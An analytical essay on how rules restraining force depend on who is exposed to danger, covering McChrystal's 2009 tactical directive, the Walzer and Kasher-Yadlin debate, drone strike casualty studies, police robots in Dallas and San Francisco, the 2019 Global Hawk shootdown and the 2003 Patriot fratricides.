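The self-defence exception limited how much danger soldiers had to accept. Commanders could protect their troops' lives in self-defence where they had "no other options" to counter the threat effectively, under wording that ISAF's *Gen. Petraeus updates guidance on use of force* (2010) describes as unchanged from the previous version. The exception did not cover a unit in danger that could safely withdraw, because it still had an option. The Los Angeles Times (2009) described the goal as keeping close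 air support for troops in imminent danger of being overrun.

A U.S. Army Ranger commander told Felter and Shapiro how this could work in practice. A platoon came under fire from a two-storey compound, and one Ranger was seriously wounded. The others fired grenades and rockets but could not get through the thick walls. They asked for a missile strike from an Apache helicopter. Their superiors refused and told them to withdraw.

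The directive was an exposure-based restraint, since permission to bomb a house depended partly on how much danger the troops faced. The danger did not have to be the shooter's own, so a pilot who was quite safe could bomb to save a platoon below him. Unlike in the mutual-risk argument over Kosovo, danger counted here as a reason the strike was necessary, not as a test of whether the fight was fair.

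How much the self-defence exception allowed depended on what counted as a threat, so commanders could change its scope without changing its wording. One investigator told Gaston (2017) that American troops' use of self-defence and "hostile intent" was a main cause of civilian casualties in 2011 and 2012. A British soldier warned her that a narrow reading would get more soldiers killed.

### Whose life comes first

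McChrystal argued for restraint mainly on strategic grounds, because he thought ISAF would lose if Afghans turned against it. That same spring, philosophers were debating whether soldiers owe civilians this restraint even when it does not help win the war.

The traditional starting point is the doctrine of double effect. It allows an attack on a military target that will foreseeably kill civilians, provided the attacker does not intend the deaths and the deaths are not disproportionate to the military gain. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Walzer argued that this test was too easy to satisfy. He added a duty of due care, which requires a soldier to intend that civilians not die and to act on that intention, even at some risk to himself.

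Walzer's example comes from the First World War. Frank Richards, a British soldier, had orders to throw grenades into French cellars where German soldiers might be hiding. He worried that families might be down there too, so he shouted a warning first, although any Germans could then have come out shooting. Luban (2011), in *Risk Taking and Force Protection*, stresses that Walzer saw this as what we should expect of any soldier, not as heroism.

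Asa Kasher, a philosopher at Tel Aviv University, and Amos Yadlin, an Israeli general, disagreed in 2005. In Luban's summary, they rank a state's duty to spare its own civilians, and others under its effective control, above the safety of its soldiers, and the soldiers' safety above that of enemy civilians outside its control. They argue that a soldier is a "citizen in uniform", often a conscript, to whom the state owes protection that it does not owe foreigners.

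Margalit and Walzer replied in May 2009, after Israel's war in Gaza, with four imagined cases in which Hezbollah fighters seize an Israeli kibbutz and the army has to recapture it. The civilians inside are Israelis in one case, American supporters of Israel in another, American protesters against Israel in a third, and Lebanese villagers brought in by Hezbollah as human shields in the last. Margalit and Walzer argued that soldiers must take the same risks to avoid killing the civilians in every case, because the civilians are equally innocent and differ only in nationality or opinions. *Three Problems with the “As-If” Thesis of Proportionality* (2014) calls this the "as-if" thesis, because it requires a commander to weigh civilian deaths as if the victims were his fellow citizens.

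Kasher and Yadlin answered in The New York Review of Books that a kibbutz in Israel is under Israel's effective control, so nothing about Gaza follows from the cases. Margalit and Walzer replied that an army in control of a place does not need to fight its way in. Luban thinks Margalit and Walzer won this exchange, and he seems right.

The two sides also disagreed about what counted as a "cost". Kasher and Yadlin accepted that an army must make an effort to spare civilians, and cited more than 150,000 warning calls to people in Gaza. But they denied that soldiers had to risk their lives. Margalit and Walzer objected that some civilians always stay behind because they are old or sick or have nowhere to go, so the army has to find out who is still there, which will probably put soldiers at risk.

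The political scientist Shlomo Avineri thought it preposterous to expect an army to take as much care of enemy civilians as of its own. Margalit and Walzer then narrowed their claim. They argued that a state must protect its own people against any attacker but owes foreigners no such general protection. When its own attack endangers people, however, it must try to reduce that danger, whatever their nationality. This answers Avineri fairly well, because avoiding killing people is a much smaller task than protecting them from every attacker.

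In *Human Life in the War on Terrorism*, Kasher and Yadlin (2016) raised a more practical objection. A soldier may ask his state why it is risking his life, and they thought "some risk" was too vague an answer. Commanders also cannot coordinate a large force if each decides for himself how much risk to accept. Kasher and Yadlin preferred to ask whether a risk was justified or excessive. In Gaza, they considered it excessive to send soldiers in to separate terrorists from the remaining neighbours after warnings had gone out and most people had left.

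Walzer (2016), in *Response to Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin*, pointed out that Kasher and Yadlin also accepted proportionality, which will sometimes rule out the attack that is safest for the soldiers. The soldiers must then use a riskier method, so accepting proportionality means accepting "some risk" too. If Kasher and Yadlin reject every additional risk, proportionality no longer restrains anyone.

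Kasher and Yadlin can reply that protecting soldiers is a military advantage, to be weighed against civilian deaths. Luban accepts that the law lets commanders give it weight, but that weight cannot be absolute, or an army could destroy any neighbourhood to save one soldier. He adds that the law does not distinguish between civilians by nationality or specify how much risk soldiers must take. Walzer therefore has the better argument that soldiers must accept some risk to spare foreign civilians, but Kasher and Yadlin are right that a sergeant cannot work out from Walzer's principle how much risk to accept.

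McChrystal partly filled this gap by naming the weapon and the kind of building that concerned him most, and by saying when self-defence took priority, though he did not settle how much risk soldiers should accept either. His order does not show that Kasher and Yadlin were wrong about Gaza. They argued that Afghanistan was different because ISAF was there to protect Afghans and support their government, while Israel was fighting in Gaza to protect Israelis.

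### What happened to civilians and soldiers

Felter and Shapiro report that in the year after the directive, civilian casualties attributed to American, NATO and Afghan forces fell by 28 per cent. Deaths from air attacks fell by more than a third. Because fighting increased during the summer of 2009, it is also useful to compare casualties with the number of combat incidents. ISAF had been causing about one civilian casualty for every 25 incidents, and this rate halved.

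The timing makes it harder to credit the directive with the fall in risk from ISAF. In Felter and Shapiro's data the fall began in late May, but McChrystal took command only on 15 June and issued his directive in July. Their use of four-week averages makes the dates slightly imprecise, but probably not by five weeks. The Farah strike may already have made commanders more careful.

The campaign to reduce civilian deaths probably worked as a whole, but the figures can't isolate the effect of the limits on bombing homes, because other things were changing too. McChrystal also issued new rules on driving and on when to escalate force, along with general guidance on counterinsurgency, and he requested 40,000 more troops. NATO (2009) had already presented a tactical directive against civilian casualties in January, and the Pulitzer Center reports that an ISAF spokesman described McChrystal's as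 the latest of many.

Total civilian deaths rose sharply that year, and insurgents caused most of them. Felter and Shapiro think the restraint probably contributed, because it protected Taliban fighters as well as civilians. But in their data to January 2010, insurgents caused a steady rate of roughly 0.15 civilian casualties per combat incident. The increase may therefore reflect more fighting, though fighters whom ISAF had spared could have caused some of it.

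The harm to soldiers is harder to establish. Felter and Shapiro report incidents and complaints, but not how many soldiers died because someone withheld fire. Total deaths would not show this either, since sending more troops into contested districts could raise the death toll under any rules.

Restraint may also have saved soldiers' lives. In January 2010 a crowd in Helmand province, angered by a false Taliban rumour that Americans had defaced a Koran, threw rocks and bricks at a unit of U.S. Marines, giving several of them concussions. The rules allowed the Marines to escalate, but none did. In the following months the unit was among the most successful at finding roadside bombs, largely because local people told them where the bombs were.

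That is one unit, and it may have been unusually good in other ways. There is also some statistical evidence. In Iraq, a typical incident in which coalition forces harmed civilians led to about two more insurgent attacks in the average district over the next two weeks. An ISAF study in Afghanistan found that attacks stayed higher for fourteen weeks after ISAF killed civilians. Felter led the advisory team that produced this study, so he was not a neutral observer. If its findings are right, the directive endangered some soldiers in firefights and later protected others on the roads, so a soldier pinned down outside a compound took on more risk and might never benefit.

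Many soldiers disliked the policy, which became known as "courageous restraint". A senior British sergeant in Helmand agreed that ISAF had killed too many civilians, but complained that his men were under fire and could not shoot back. One Ranger commander said his men complied largely because they feared getting their unit into trouble with headquarters. A British general proposed a medal for holding fire, but it was not adopted. Complaints also reached Congress. These accounts don't show how most soldiers felt, because those who resented the rules had more reason to talk to reporters.

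General David Petraeus replaced McChrystal in July 2010 and issued his own directive in August. He called protecting Afghan civilians and protecting troops equally moral imperatives, and he forbade subordinate commanders to add restrictions without his approval. Some troops had been avoiding air strikes even when they were appropriate, according to The Irish Times' *Petraeus clarifies rules on air strikes*. Officers had apparently made the rule stricter as they passed it down the chain of command because they feared being blamed for civilian deaths.

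Under Petraeus, a commander now had to determine that no civilians were present before approving a strike. If he could not tell, he could approve it only under two conditions, which ISAF kept secret but said concerned the risk to its own and Afghan forces. The exception for soldiers in danger therefore remained after the change of command.

### Drone strikes and crewed strikes

By Schulzke's reasoning, drone crews should have found it easier to hold fire. President Obama claimed in May 2013 that conventional air power was "far less precise than drones". Weeks later, Ackerman (2013) reported that a study by Larry Lewis, an analyst who advised the U.S. military, contradicted Obama's claim.

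Lewis used classified data on air strikes in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011. He found that a drone strike was about ten times ("an order of magnitude") as likely as a strike by a crewed aircraft to harm at least one civilian, according to the unclassified summary reproduced in Geographical Imaginations' *Drones and civilian casualties in Afghanistan* (2013). When strikes did harm civilians, drones and crewed aircraft caused about the same number of casualties per strike.

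Ackerman's report opened with the claim that drones had caused ten times more civilian casualties, but the tenfold figure was a rate per strike. Lewis later explained, in a passage quoted in Geographical Imaginations' *Playing a blinder*, that the ratio did not mean drones had harmed more civilians in total, because the numbers of strikes were very different. Drones accounted for about 5 or 6 per cent of weapon releases. If strikes divided in the same proportion, a tenfold rate would mean that drones carried out roughly a third of the strikes that harmed civilians.

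Lewis and Sarah Holewinski, who ran the Center for Civilians in Conflict, said one reason was that drone operators and analysts had too little training in avoiding harm to civilians, and that more training would take time away from missions. Lewis also found that crews misidentified people, for example by mistaking men digging a drainage ditch for insurgents burying a bomb. On this account, the aircraft was not the problem, and better training could narrow the gap.

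Geographical Imaginations suggests another explanation, that the video made crews feel so close to the troops they were supporting that they saw almost any nearby Afghan as a threat. This is speculative, but it would explain why a crew in no danger might hurry, since the troops on the screen were in danger and could not wait.

The data remain secret, so outsiders cannot check how many strikes Lewis compared, how the military decided who was a civilian, or whether drones and crewed aircraft flew similar missions. If commanders sent drones after people who were harder to identify, some of the gap would come from the mission. The Council on Foreign Relations used public data to estimate that drone strikes were about thirty times more likely to kill a civilian. Its comparison included air campaigns in Iraq and Syria, so it is not an independent check of Lewis's figure for Afghanistan.

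A count by aircraft also misses cases where a drone found the target and a crewed aircraft attacked it. In February 2010 a Predator drone followed three vehicles in Uruzgan province, and its surveillance helped to make them a target. A military lawyer who knew McChrystal's directive was monitoring the video, and the Americans planned to stop the vehicles with helicopters and find out who was inside. Before they could do so, two attack helicopters fired and killed between 15 and 21 civilians.

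Lewis's figures, if they are right, suggest that safety does not make a crew careful without training.

### When only equipment is at risk

If an army sends an armed ground robot to the compound instead of a platoon, Kasher and Yadlin's main objection to accepting more risk no longer applies, because a robot is not a citizen in uniform. Their ranking gives soldiers' lives priority over those of foreign civilians, but it gives equipment no such priority. They and Walzer should be able to agree that the army must accept a great deal of risk to the robot before letting it fire.

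The distinction between cost and jeopardy also becomes more convincing when a robot checks for civilians. Margalit and Walzer doubted that soldiers could do this without endangering themselves, but a robot can go up to the door and look inside, and the army risks losing only an expensive machine. In their 2009 article, which the blog basmanroselaw (2009) quotes, Margalit and Walzer said soldiers could show their intention to spare civilians only through "the risks the soldiers themselves accept". A commander who uses a robot loses that way of proving good faith and would have to show his intention by what he is willing to give up, such as the machine, time or the target.

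An order to hold fire would then put no operator's life at risk, but other people could still die as a result. Soldiers in a patrol that the robot is covering may be killed, as they might be if a commander refused an air strike, and so may villagers whom the gunmen are about to attack. Whether anyone may use force to defend the robot itself is a separate question.

McChrystal's exception would therefore have to cover danger to people near the robot, and someone would have to judge whether those people had another way out. That person would need to know whether a wounded man could move, whether the road behind him was clear and how long the platoon could hold on. McChrystal wrote that he could not prescribe the right use of force for every situation, so he relied on junior leaders to understand his intent. An engineer coding the same exception would have to define "no other options" before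 the robot reached the compound.

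## Police robots and a downed drone: self-defence when no operator is in danger

McChrystal's self-defence exception made sense because a soldier outside a compound could die there. The operator of a remote-controlled robot may be a street or a continent away, so if he kills somebody with it, he needs a justification other than his own safety. American police looked for such a justification in Dallas in 2016 and in San Francisco in 2022, and in 2019 an American president had to decide how many people he would kill in response to the downing of an uncrewed drone. None of these machines chose its own target, but anyone who writes a rule for an autonomous weapon will also have to decide whether danger to the machine can help justify killing.

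### Dallas, 2016

On 7 July 2016 Micah Johnson, a former Army reservist, shot dead five police officers during a protest in downtown Dallas. Police cornered him in a community college and negotiated for hours. According to KERA News' *Dallas Officers Who Killed July 7 Gunman Face No Charges* (2018), police chief David Brown recalled that Johnson asked how many officers he had hit and told negotiators how many more he wanted to kill. After another exchange of gunfire, Brown's team attached a pound of C-4 explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, steered the robot to within a few feet of him and set off the charge.

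Brown said his officers had improvised the plan in 15 or 20 minutes, the German broadcaster DW reported. The department later released twelve pages of training material for the robot. MuckRock's *Dallas Police release training materials regarding its now infamous bomb robot* found no sign in them that anyone had previously thought of arming it. The robotics expert Peter Singer knew of no earlier case of police using a robot to kill, according to The Texas Tribune's *Police Use of Robot to Kill Dallas Suspect Unprecedented, Experts Say* (2016).

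Brown defended the decision by saying that "other options would have exposed our officers to great danger" (WGBH, 2016) and that without the bomb Johnson "would have hurt more officers" (The Washington Times, 2016). Brown could have avoided the first danger by not sending officers in to get Johnson, but Johnson could still have broken out or started shooting again.

If a robot can reach a gunman, police don't have to storm the building, so the danger of storming it is a much weaker reason to kill him. Police then have to show that waiting is dangerous too. Brown had some reason to think it was, because Johnson was armed, had already killed five people and, according to Brown, had material for explosives. But police had him surrounded, and a robot that could carry a bomb to within a few feet of him could presumably have carried tear gas instead.

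Brown's decision was probably defensible given what he knew that night, but outsiders can't fully check this because the authorities withheld the ballistic reports and the transcripts of the negotiations. In January 2018 a grand jury declined to bring charges, which settled the officers' criminal liability but left open what rule should apply the next time police use a robot this way. Currie Myers, a retired Kansas sheriff, told The Texas Tribune that the use of the robot was reasonable and that police departments now needed guidelines for it.

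### San Francisco, 2022

San Francisco tried to write such a guideline six years later, as part of a wider policy on military equipment for its police. Aaron Peskin, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, first proposed a ban: "Robots shall not be used as a Use of Force against any person." Mission Local (2022) reported that the police crossed this out. In their version, police could use robots to kill only if a "risk of loss of life" to the public or officers was imminent and outweighed any other force option.

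The outweighing clause hardly makes sense, since a risk cannot outweigh an option. Peskin negotiated a clearer condition, which required officers to find that they could not subdue the threat with other kinds of force or de-escalation, or to conclude that these would not work. The supervisors approved this eight to three on 29 November, according to 48 Hills' *Supes approve killer robots, 8-3* (2022).

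The San Francisco police had in mind a use of robots similar to the one in Dallas. *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* describes a robot carrying an explosive charge to break into a building where an armed suspect is hiding, or to incapacitate or disorient the suspect. It acknowledges that the charge could kill. Only the chief and two other senior officers could authorise using a robot as a potentially deadly option.

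On 6 December the supervisors reversed their decision and sent the policy back to committee. Government Fleet reported that the supervisors would amend it to bar robots from using deadly force, but intended to keep debating the question.

The approved wording would probably have allowed the Dallas bomb. The chief had authorised it, negotiation had failed, and he believed that officers' lives were at stake. Requiring a senior officer's approval gives the decision to someone who is not under fire and can lose his job over it. But that officer depends on what people at the scene tell him, and in Dallas the chief approved a plan that was less than half an hour old.

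### Whose danger counts

The San Francisco test closely resembles the international standard for police shootings. The United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials* allow police to use firearms against people in self-defence or in defence of others against "the imminent threat of death or serious injury". The Principles add a few related cases, such as arresting someone who poses such a danger, and allow intentional killing only when it is strictly unavoidable to protect life. San Francisco's wording was slightly narrower because it covered a risk to life but not serious injury.

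Both texts allow deadly force only when people are in danger, and a robot is not a person. Suppose a man alone in a flat attacks a police robot with a hammer. An officer could shoot him if he were swinging at her head, but the operator watching through the robot's camera may not kill him, because only a machine is at risk. If the man instead points a gun at a hostage, the operator may kill him when nothing less will save her. The operator's own safety makes no difference, as with a police marksman.

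A threat to the robot can also be a threat to a person. If officers have parked the robot in front of a wounded colleague as a shield, a man who destroys it can then shoot her. The test still works as long as the operator considers the danger to her and disregards any damage to the robot.

A restraint that once depended on the shooter's own risk can therefore become a rule for police robots without much loss. The drafters need only drop self-defence and keep the defence of others. The San Francisco text did not make clear which dangers to officers counted. "Risk of loss of life" to officers may be imminent simply because they are about to go through a door. A stricter rule would ignore any danger that officers could avoid by staying back or by sending in the robot unarmed. Some sieges would last longer, and police would need people and money to keep streets closed, but the rule would prevent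 police from creating the emergency that justifies using the bomb.

Somebody must also judge whether a danger is imminent. In 2014 Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, asked whether remote-controlled weapons should be as readily lawful for police as in armed conflict. Common Dreams (2014) reports his concern that when officers are less personally involved in using force, it is harder to say who is responsible if something goes wrong. In San Francisco three named ranks would have been responsible. Responsibility would be less clear for an autonomous machine. Human Rights Watch also doubts that such a machine could tell peaceful protesters from violent ones or judge how much force a situation requires.

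### The Global Hawk, 2019

On 19 June 2019 Iran shot down a U.S. Navy version of the Global Hawk, a large uncrewed surveillance aircraft, with a surface-to-air missile. The date is from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Why Trump Called Off a US Military Strike on Iran*. American forces prepared to strike three sites in Iran. President Trump wrote on Twitter that he had asked how many people would die and that a general had told him 150. He wrote that he stopped the strike ten minutes beforehand because it was "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone".

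His accounts are not entirely consistent. He told NBC that he had never given final approval and that no planes were in the air, but DW noted that earlier reports had planes and ships already mobilised. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2019), he described imagining 150 people dead within half an hour of his saying "go ahead". He may have had other reasons for stopping, since he had long opposed a war in the Middle East. But he chose to explain the decision by the drone's lack of a crew, and he presumably expected the public to accept that explanation.

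Trump compared 150 deaths with the loss of a machine. Proportionality in international humanitarian law counts only harm to civilians, and he did not say how many of the 150 were civilians. When a state claims self-defence, lawyers ask instead how much force it needs to stop or repel the attack. Trump's comparison was closer to an ordinary sense of fairness, and it might have allowed a strike that wrecked the missile battery while nobody was near it.

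It is also legally uncertain whether the United States could have claimed self-defence. A state may use force in self-defence against an "armed attack", and *Disruptive Technology and the Future of International Law* questions whether destroying an uncrewed system qualifies. It cites the *Nicaragua* and *Oil Platforms* cases at the International Court of Justice as rejecting the idea that every unlawful use of force is an armed attack. Even if the shootdown was an armed attack, the response would have to be necessary and proportionate.

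Iran said it had spared an American P-8 patrol plane flying near the drone with 35 people aboard, according to WOAI (2019). Iran had an interest in looking restrained, so the claim deserves some caution. If it is true, both governments treated shooting down an empty aircraft as much less serious than shooting down a crewed one. Because nobody would die, Iran was more willing to shoot and Trump was more willing to let it go. Critics of drones usually expect them to make force easier to use, and the drone over the Gulf may have done that for Iran while making it easier for the United States not to retaliate. A single incident can't show which effect is stronger, and another president might have ordered a strike over the loss of such an expensive aircraft.

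### When American forces may defend a machine

Trump was deciding how to respond after the drone had been downed. A commander who still has time to save an aircraft works under America's standing rules of engagement, which date from 2005 and are partly secret. The *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a guide for American military lawyers, reprints the unclassified parts and explains the main terms.

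A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or people and property it has designated for protection. It includes force used directly to impede the forces' mission. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force of this kind, though "imminent" need not mean immediate. Unit self-defence is a commander's right and duty to protect his unit, and other American forces nearby, against hostile acts and hostile intent. Soldiers may normally defend themselves too, but this counts as part of defending the unit, and their commander may restrict it. The response may be more intense than the attack, but no more than is needed to answer it decisively.

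These definitions cover more than the police test does. A missile fired at a surveillance drone impedes the drone's mission and is arguably an attack on American forces, although it threatens nobody's life. But the handbook also says that in most operations short of war, troops may not use deadly force to protect property that is not essential to the mission. It suggests a training exercise in which a man tries to steal ration packs. The soldier guarding them may use non-deadly force, and may kill the thief only to save his own life if the thief threatens it. A robot guard has no life to threaten, so deadly force would not be allowed unless the commander considered the robot itself essential to the mission.

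Much therefore depends on whether a commander treats the machine as part of his forces or as property. Lin (2016), in *Drones and the Standing Rules of Engagement Regarding Self-Defense*, gives a harder example. When an anti-aircraft radar locks on to a crewed American aircraft, the pilot may be entitled to destroy the radar with a missile. Lin asks whether the operator of an armed drone would have the same authority, and says he has no opinion.

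The operator has a good case for firing if the drone is watching over a patrol that would walk into an ambush without it. If the drone is alone over a coastline, the operator would be killing the radar's crew to save equipment. The American wording may allow that, but there is a good reason to forbid it. A pilot has seconds to guess whether a missile will follow the radar beam, and may die if he guesses wrong, while a drone operator can wait and find out, risking only the drone. Gaston reports that most European countries take a narrower view of self-defence, rooted in their domestic law. A soldier trained on that view would probably find it hard to justify killing someone to save an unmanned aircraft.

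In all these rules the right of self-defence belongs to a commander or a soldier, not to the machine. But a commander could let a weapon fire automatically to protect a vehicle, and American policy has made such weapons easier to develop. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Since 2023 it has exempted supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, if they select only "materiel targets" (equipment). The drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that the exemption makes it easier to build an armed version of Spot, the robot dog.

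The exemption for weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles removes one layer of review but does not authorise any particular shot. A similar exemption for weapons that protect bases and crewed vehicles covers only local defence to intercept sudden or massed attacks. The uncrewed-vehicle exemption has no such limit, so on paper a weapon may have more freedom when it protects an empty vehicle than when it protects a crew. A restraint based on operators' exposure to danger would allow more freedom when protecting the crew. Restricting targets to equipment is also a weaker limit than it sounds, because a radar or a truck usually has people in it.

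### Soldiers who threaten nobody

The police test cannot simply become the rule for armed robots in war, because international humanitarian law lets a force attack enemy combatants who threaten nobody at that moment. Under American rules of engagement, once the proper authority has declared an enemy force hostile, troops may attack its members without waiting for a hostile act, unless those members are surrendering or are out of action through wounds or sickness. In the handbook's phrase, the basis for attack "shifts from conduct to status". The operator of an armed robot facing such a force does not need to claim self-defence, so he may fire even though the robot cannot die.

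Geneva Academy's *Defending the Boundary* contrasts the duty under human rights law to "individuate" force, or justify it against the particular person targeted, with what it calls categorical killing under the law of war. A rule that robots may kill only to stop an imminent threat to someone's life would forbid most of the attacks that soldiers may lawfully make. An army could adopt that rule as policy, but it would then have to explain why its robots must spare a sleeping enemy company that its artillery may shell.

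The police rule is more useful to an army that does not know whom it is facing. At a checkpoint, soldiers use signs, barriers, lasers and warning shots to slow an approaching car, and the driver's reaction helps them judge whether he is hostile. The handbook calls this escalation of force. The soldiers may kill a family that misreads the signals, because they cannot let a possible car bomb reach them.

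If soldiers and bystanders are far enough away, the army can forbid a robot to fire on an approaching, unidentified vehicle merely to protect itself, because at worst the army loses the robot. This rule is much easier to code than McChrystal's "no other options", since the machine mainly has to measure how close the nearest people are. That is still difficult at a busy checkpoint, where civilian cars may be queuing within range of an explosion.

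The army would also lose some robots under this rule, because people would soon learn that they could wreck or rob one without being shot. The army could respond with non-deadly force or send soldiers to guard the robots, which would put those soldiers back in danger. It might also argue that a civilian who attacks military equipment is taking a direct part in the fighting and so loses his legal protection during the attack. That argument may well be correct in law, but a commander who relied on it would be killing people to protect machines that he had sent forward because they were expendable.

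## Patriot, 2003: supervisors who could have stopped the missile

An army can order a robot at a checkpoint to hold fire because it can accept losing the robot, but that order is much harder to give to an air-defence crew who think a missile is coming at them. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F/A-18, and killed all three airmen aboard. Both times, soldiers were supervising the weapon and could have stopped it.

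### Two ways to fire a Patriot

Patriot is a U.S. Army system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. A battery has a radar, launchers and a control station for the crew. In semi-automatic mode the system cannot fire until an operator authorises the shot, so the human is in the loop. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, which puts the human on the loop. The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

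In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley draws on more than 35 years of experience with the system, mostly as an engineering psychologist. He explains that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly and mistakes are much more likely. Its automatic mode is nearly all or nothing, with few points where an operator can influence the decision.

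When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War they used it against Iraqi Scuds, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to handle each step. There were reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no crew hit one, and the Army came to trust the mode. It then cut the crews' training and experience. Hawley warned against all this in an unpublished 1992 paper. By his own account, an investigator of the 2003 shootings told him the paper had predicted everything, and the record of what happened largely supports this.

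### The Tornado, 23 March

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes how a Patriot crew shot down a Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq at 2:48 in the morning, Kuwaiti time. As the aircraft began its descent, the crew of a nearby Patriot battery were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. A symbol on their display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, was coming directly towards them. They sent an electronic IFF (identification friend or foe) query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but received no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. Their missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

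The software classified objects by flight path and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and a descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have reflected the missiles Iraq was known to have.

Coalition aircraft could identify themselves by an encrypted signal or a simpler unencrypted one. The battery could query only the encrypted signal because it had not loaded the codes for the other. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The inquiry found no firm evidence that the IFF had answered any query during the mission. The crew could follow the procedure for returning without IFF only if they knew that theirs had failed.

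The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The ministry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was largely cut off from its battalion, not that it was firing automatically. The ministry does not name the operating mode in its summary. It says the crew launched the missile, but Hawley's account implies that batteries were generally in automatic mode at the time, so it is unclear whether somebody authorised the shot or only failed to stop it. American investigators concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

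### The F/A-18, 2 April

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

Ten days later, Patriot displays showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to radar interference. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, explains that Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could produce such "ghost tracks". The officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the officer meant only to prepare. But he either did not know or had forgotten that his batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so his order had the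 effect of an order to fire.

The interceptor's seeker searched for the ballistic missile and found Lieutenant Nathan White's F/A-18 instead. White, who was flying back to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*, died instantly. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain what they had hit. The Register (2004) reports that two Patriot missiles struck the jet. The military does not appear to have published how many seconds the supervising officer had to decide.

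The American inquiry put much of the blame on the soldiers. Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, reported that it traced the shooting to operators at two batteries. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that they had broken standard launch procedures, though the public summary did not say how. An Army board also recommended a reprimand for the officer at headquarters for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight and says the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. Both accounts could be true if the Army's training did not match its written procedures. White's father, who had flown combat missions in Vietnam, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

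The standby order was a sensible attempt to put a person back in the loop. But it left automatic mode on, so an officer could fire by mistake when he thought he was only taking a preparatory step.

### Why nobody stopped the missiles

Patriot crews had good reason to trust their system. They engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. Eight of these engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths.

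In the same thirty days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. Suppose, for illustration, that the software mistook one sortie in 5,000 for a missile. It would classify 99.98 per cent of friendly flights correctly but still produce about eight false alarms alongside nine real missiles, so nearly half of its warnings would be wrong. A crew could not easily notice this from its own control station, because most crews would never see a false alarm.

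The missing IFF reply was weak evidence that the aircraft was hostile. The board found that the encrypted IFF signal had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Crews also had few other ways to check, because American air-defence systems did not reliably share what they detected, and a Patriot battery could be "very much alone", as the board put it.

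Training made this worse. The British summary says the crew were fully trained, although a description of the Tornado shooting quoted in The Register blames "inexperienced US troops". The Army had taught the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats, not false alarms, and the Army's own board later criticised its "rote drills". More training of this kind would probably have made them fire sooner.

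Even a better-trained crew would have had a difficult job. In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works, and that they lose track of the wider situation. When something goes wrong, they may spend the available minute trying to understand what is happening. American rules required "positive human control" over such systems, but nobody had clearly defined it, and Hawley says it could mean little more than having somebody at the controls.

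The Patriot crew had a symbol on a screen, little outside information and apparently a minute to live. The West Point cadets had even less time and mostly resisted bad advice about aircraft, but a wrong answer put them in no danger.

*Machine Failing* traces much of the trouble to decisions made years before the war. Contractors fixed the requirements first and let soldiers test the system near the end, when changes were slow and expensive. Hawley recalls an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money. The study may overstate this explanation in the case of the Tornado, since loading the missing codes did not require new software. But it is right that the crew's supervision came late. Before they saw the symbol, other people had decided how broadly to define a missile, and those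 people faced no danger if the definition was wrong.

### Danger as a reason to fire

In 2003, Patriot batteries had the job of stopping ballistic missiles and could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, but they had no general air-defence role. The crew who shot down the Tornado were therefore using a permission to fire that depended on danger to themselves, much like the self-defence exception in McChrystal's directive.

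The Patriot crew's main evidence of danger was a label on a screen, whereas a platoon outside an Afghan compound knew that somebody was shooting at it. When soldiers rely on software to tell them they are exposed, an exposure-based restraint works only if the software is right. In this case it wrongly indicated that the crew was in danger, so the rule permitted the shot.

The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew had an obvious reason not to wait, because a delay could kill them if the missile was real, while a mistaken shot would harm somebody else. Their training and rules of engagement also encouraged them to fire without waiting, so it's impossible to tell how much fear contributed to the decision. The inquiry listed the training and the rules among the causes but did not list fear.

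Two days after the Tornado was shot down, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and destroyed it with a missile, but no one was hurt. The incident resembles Lin's example of a pilot who finds an anti-aircraft radar locked on to him.

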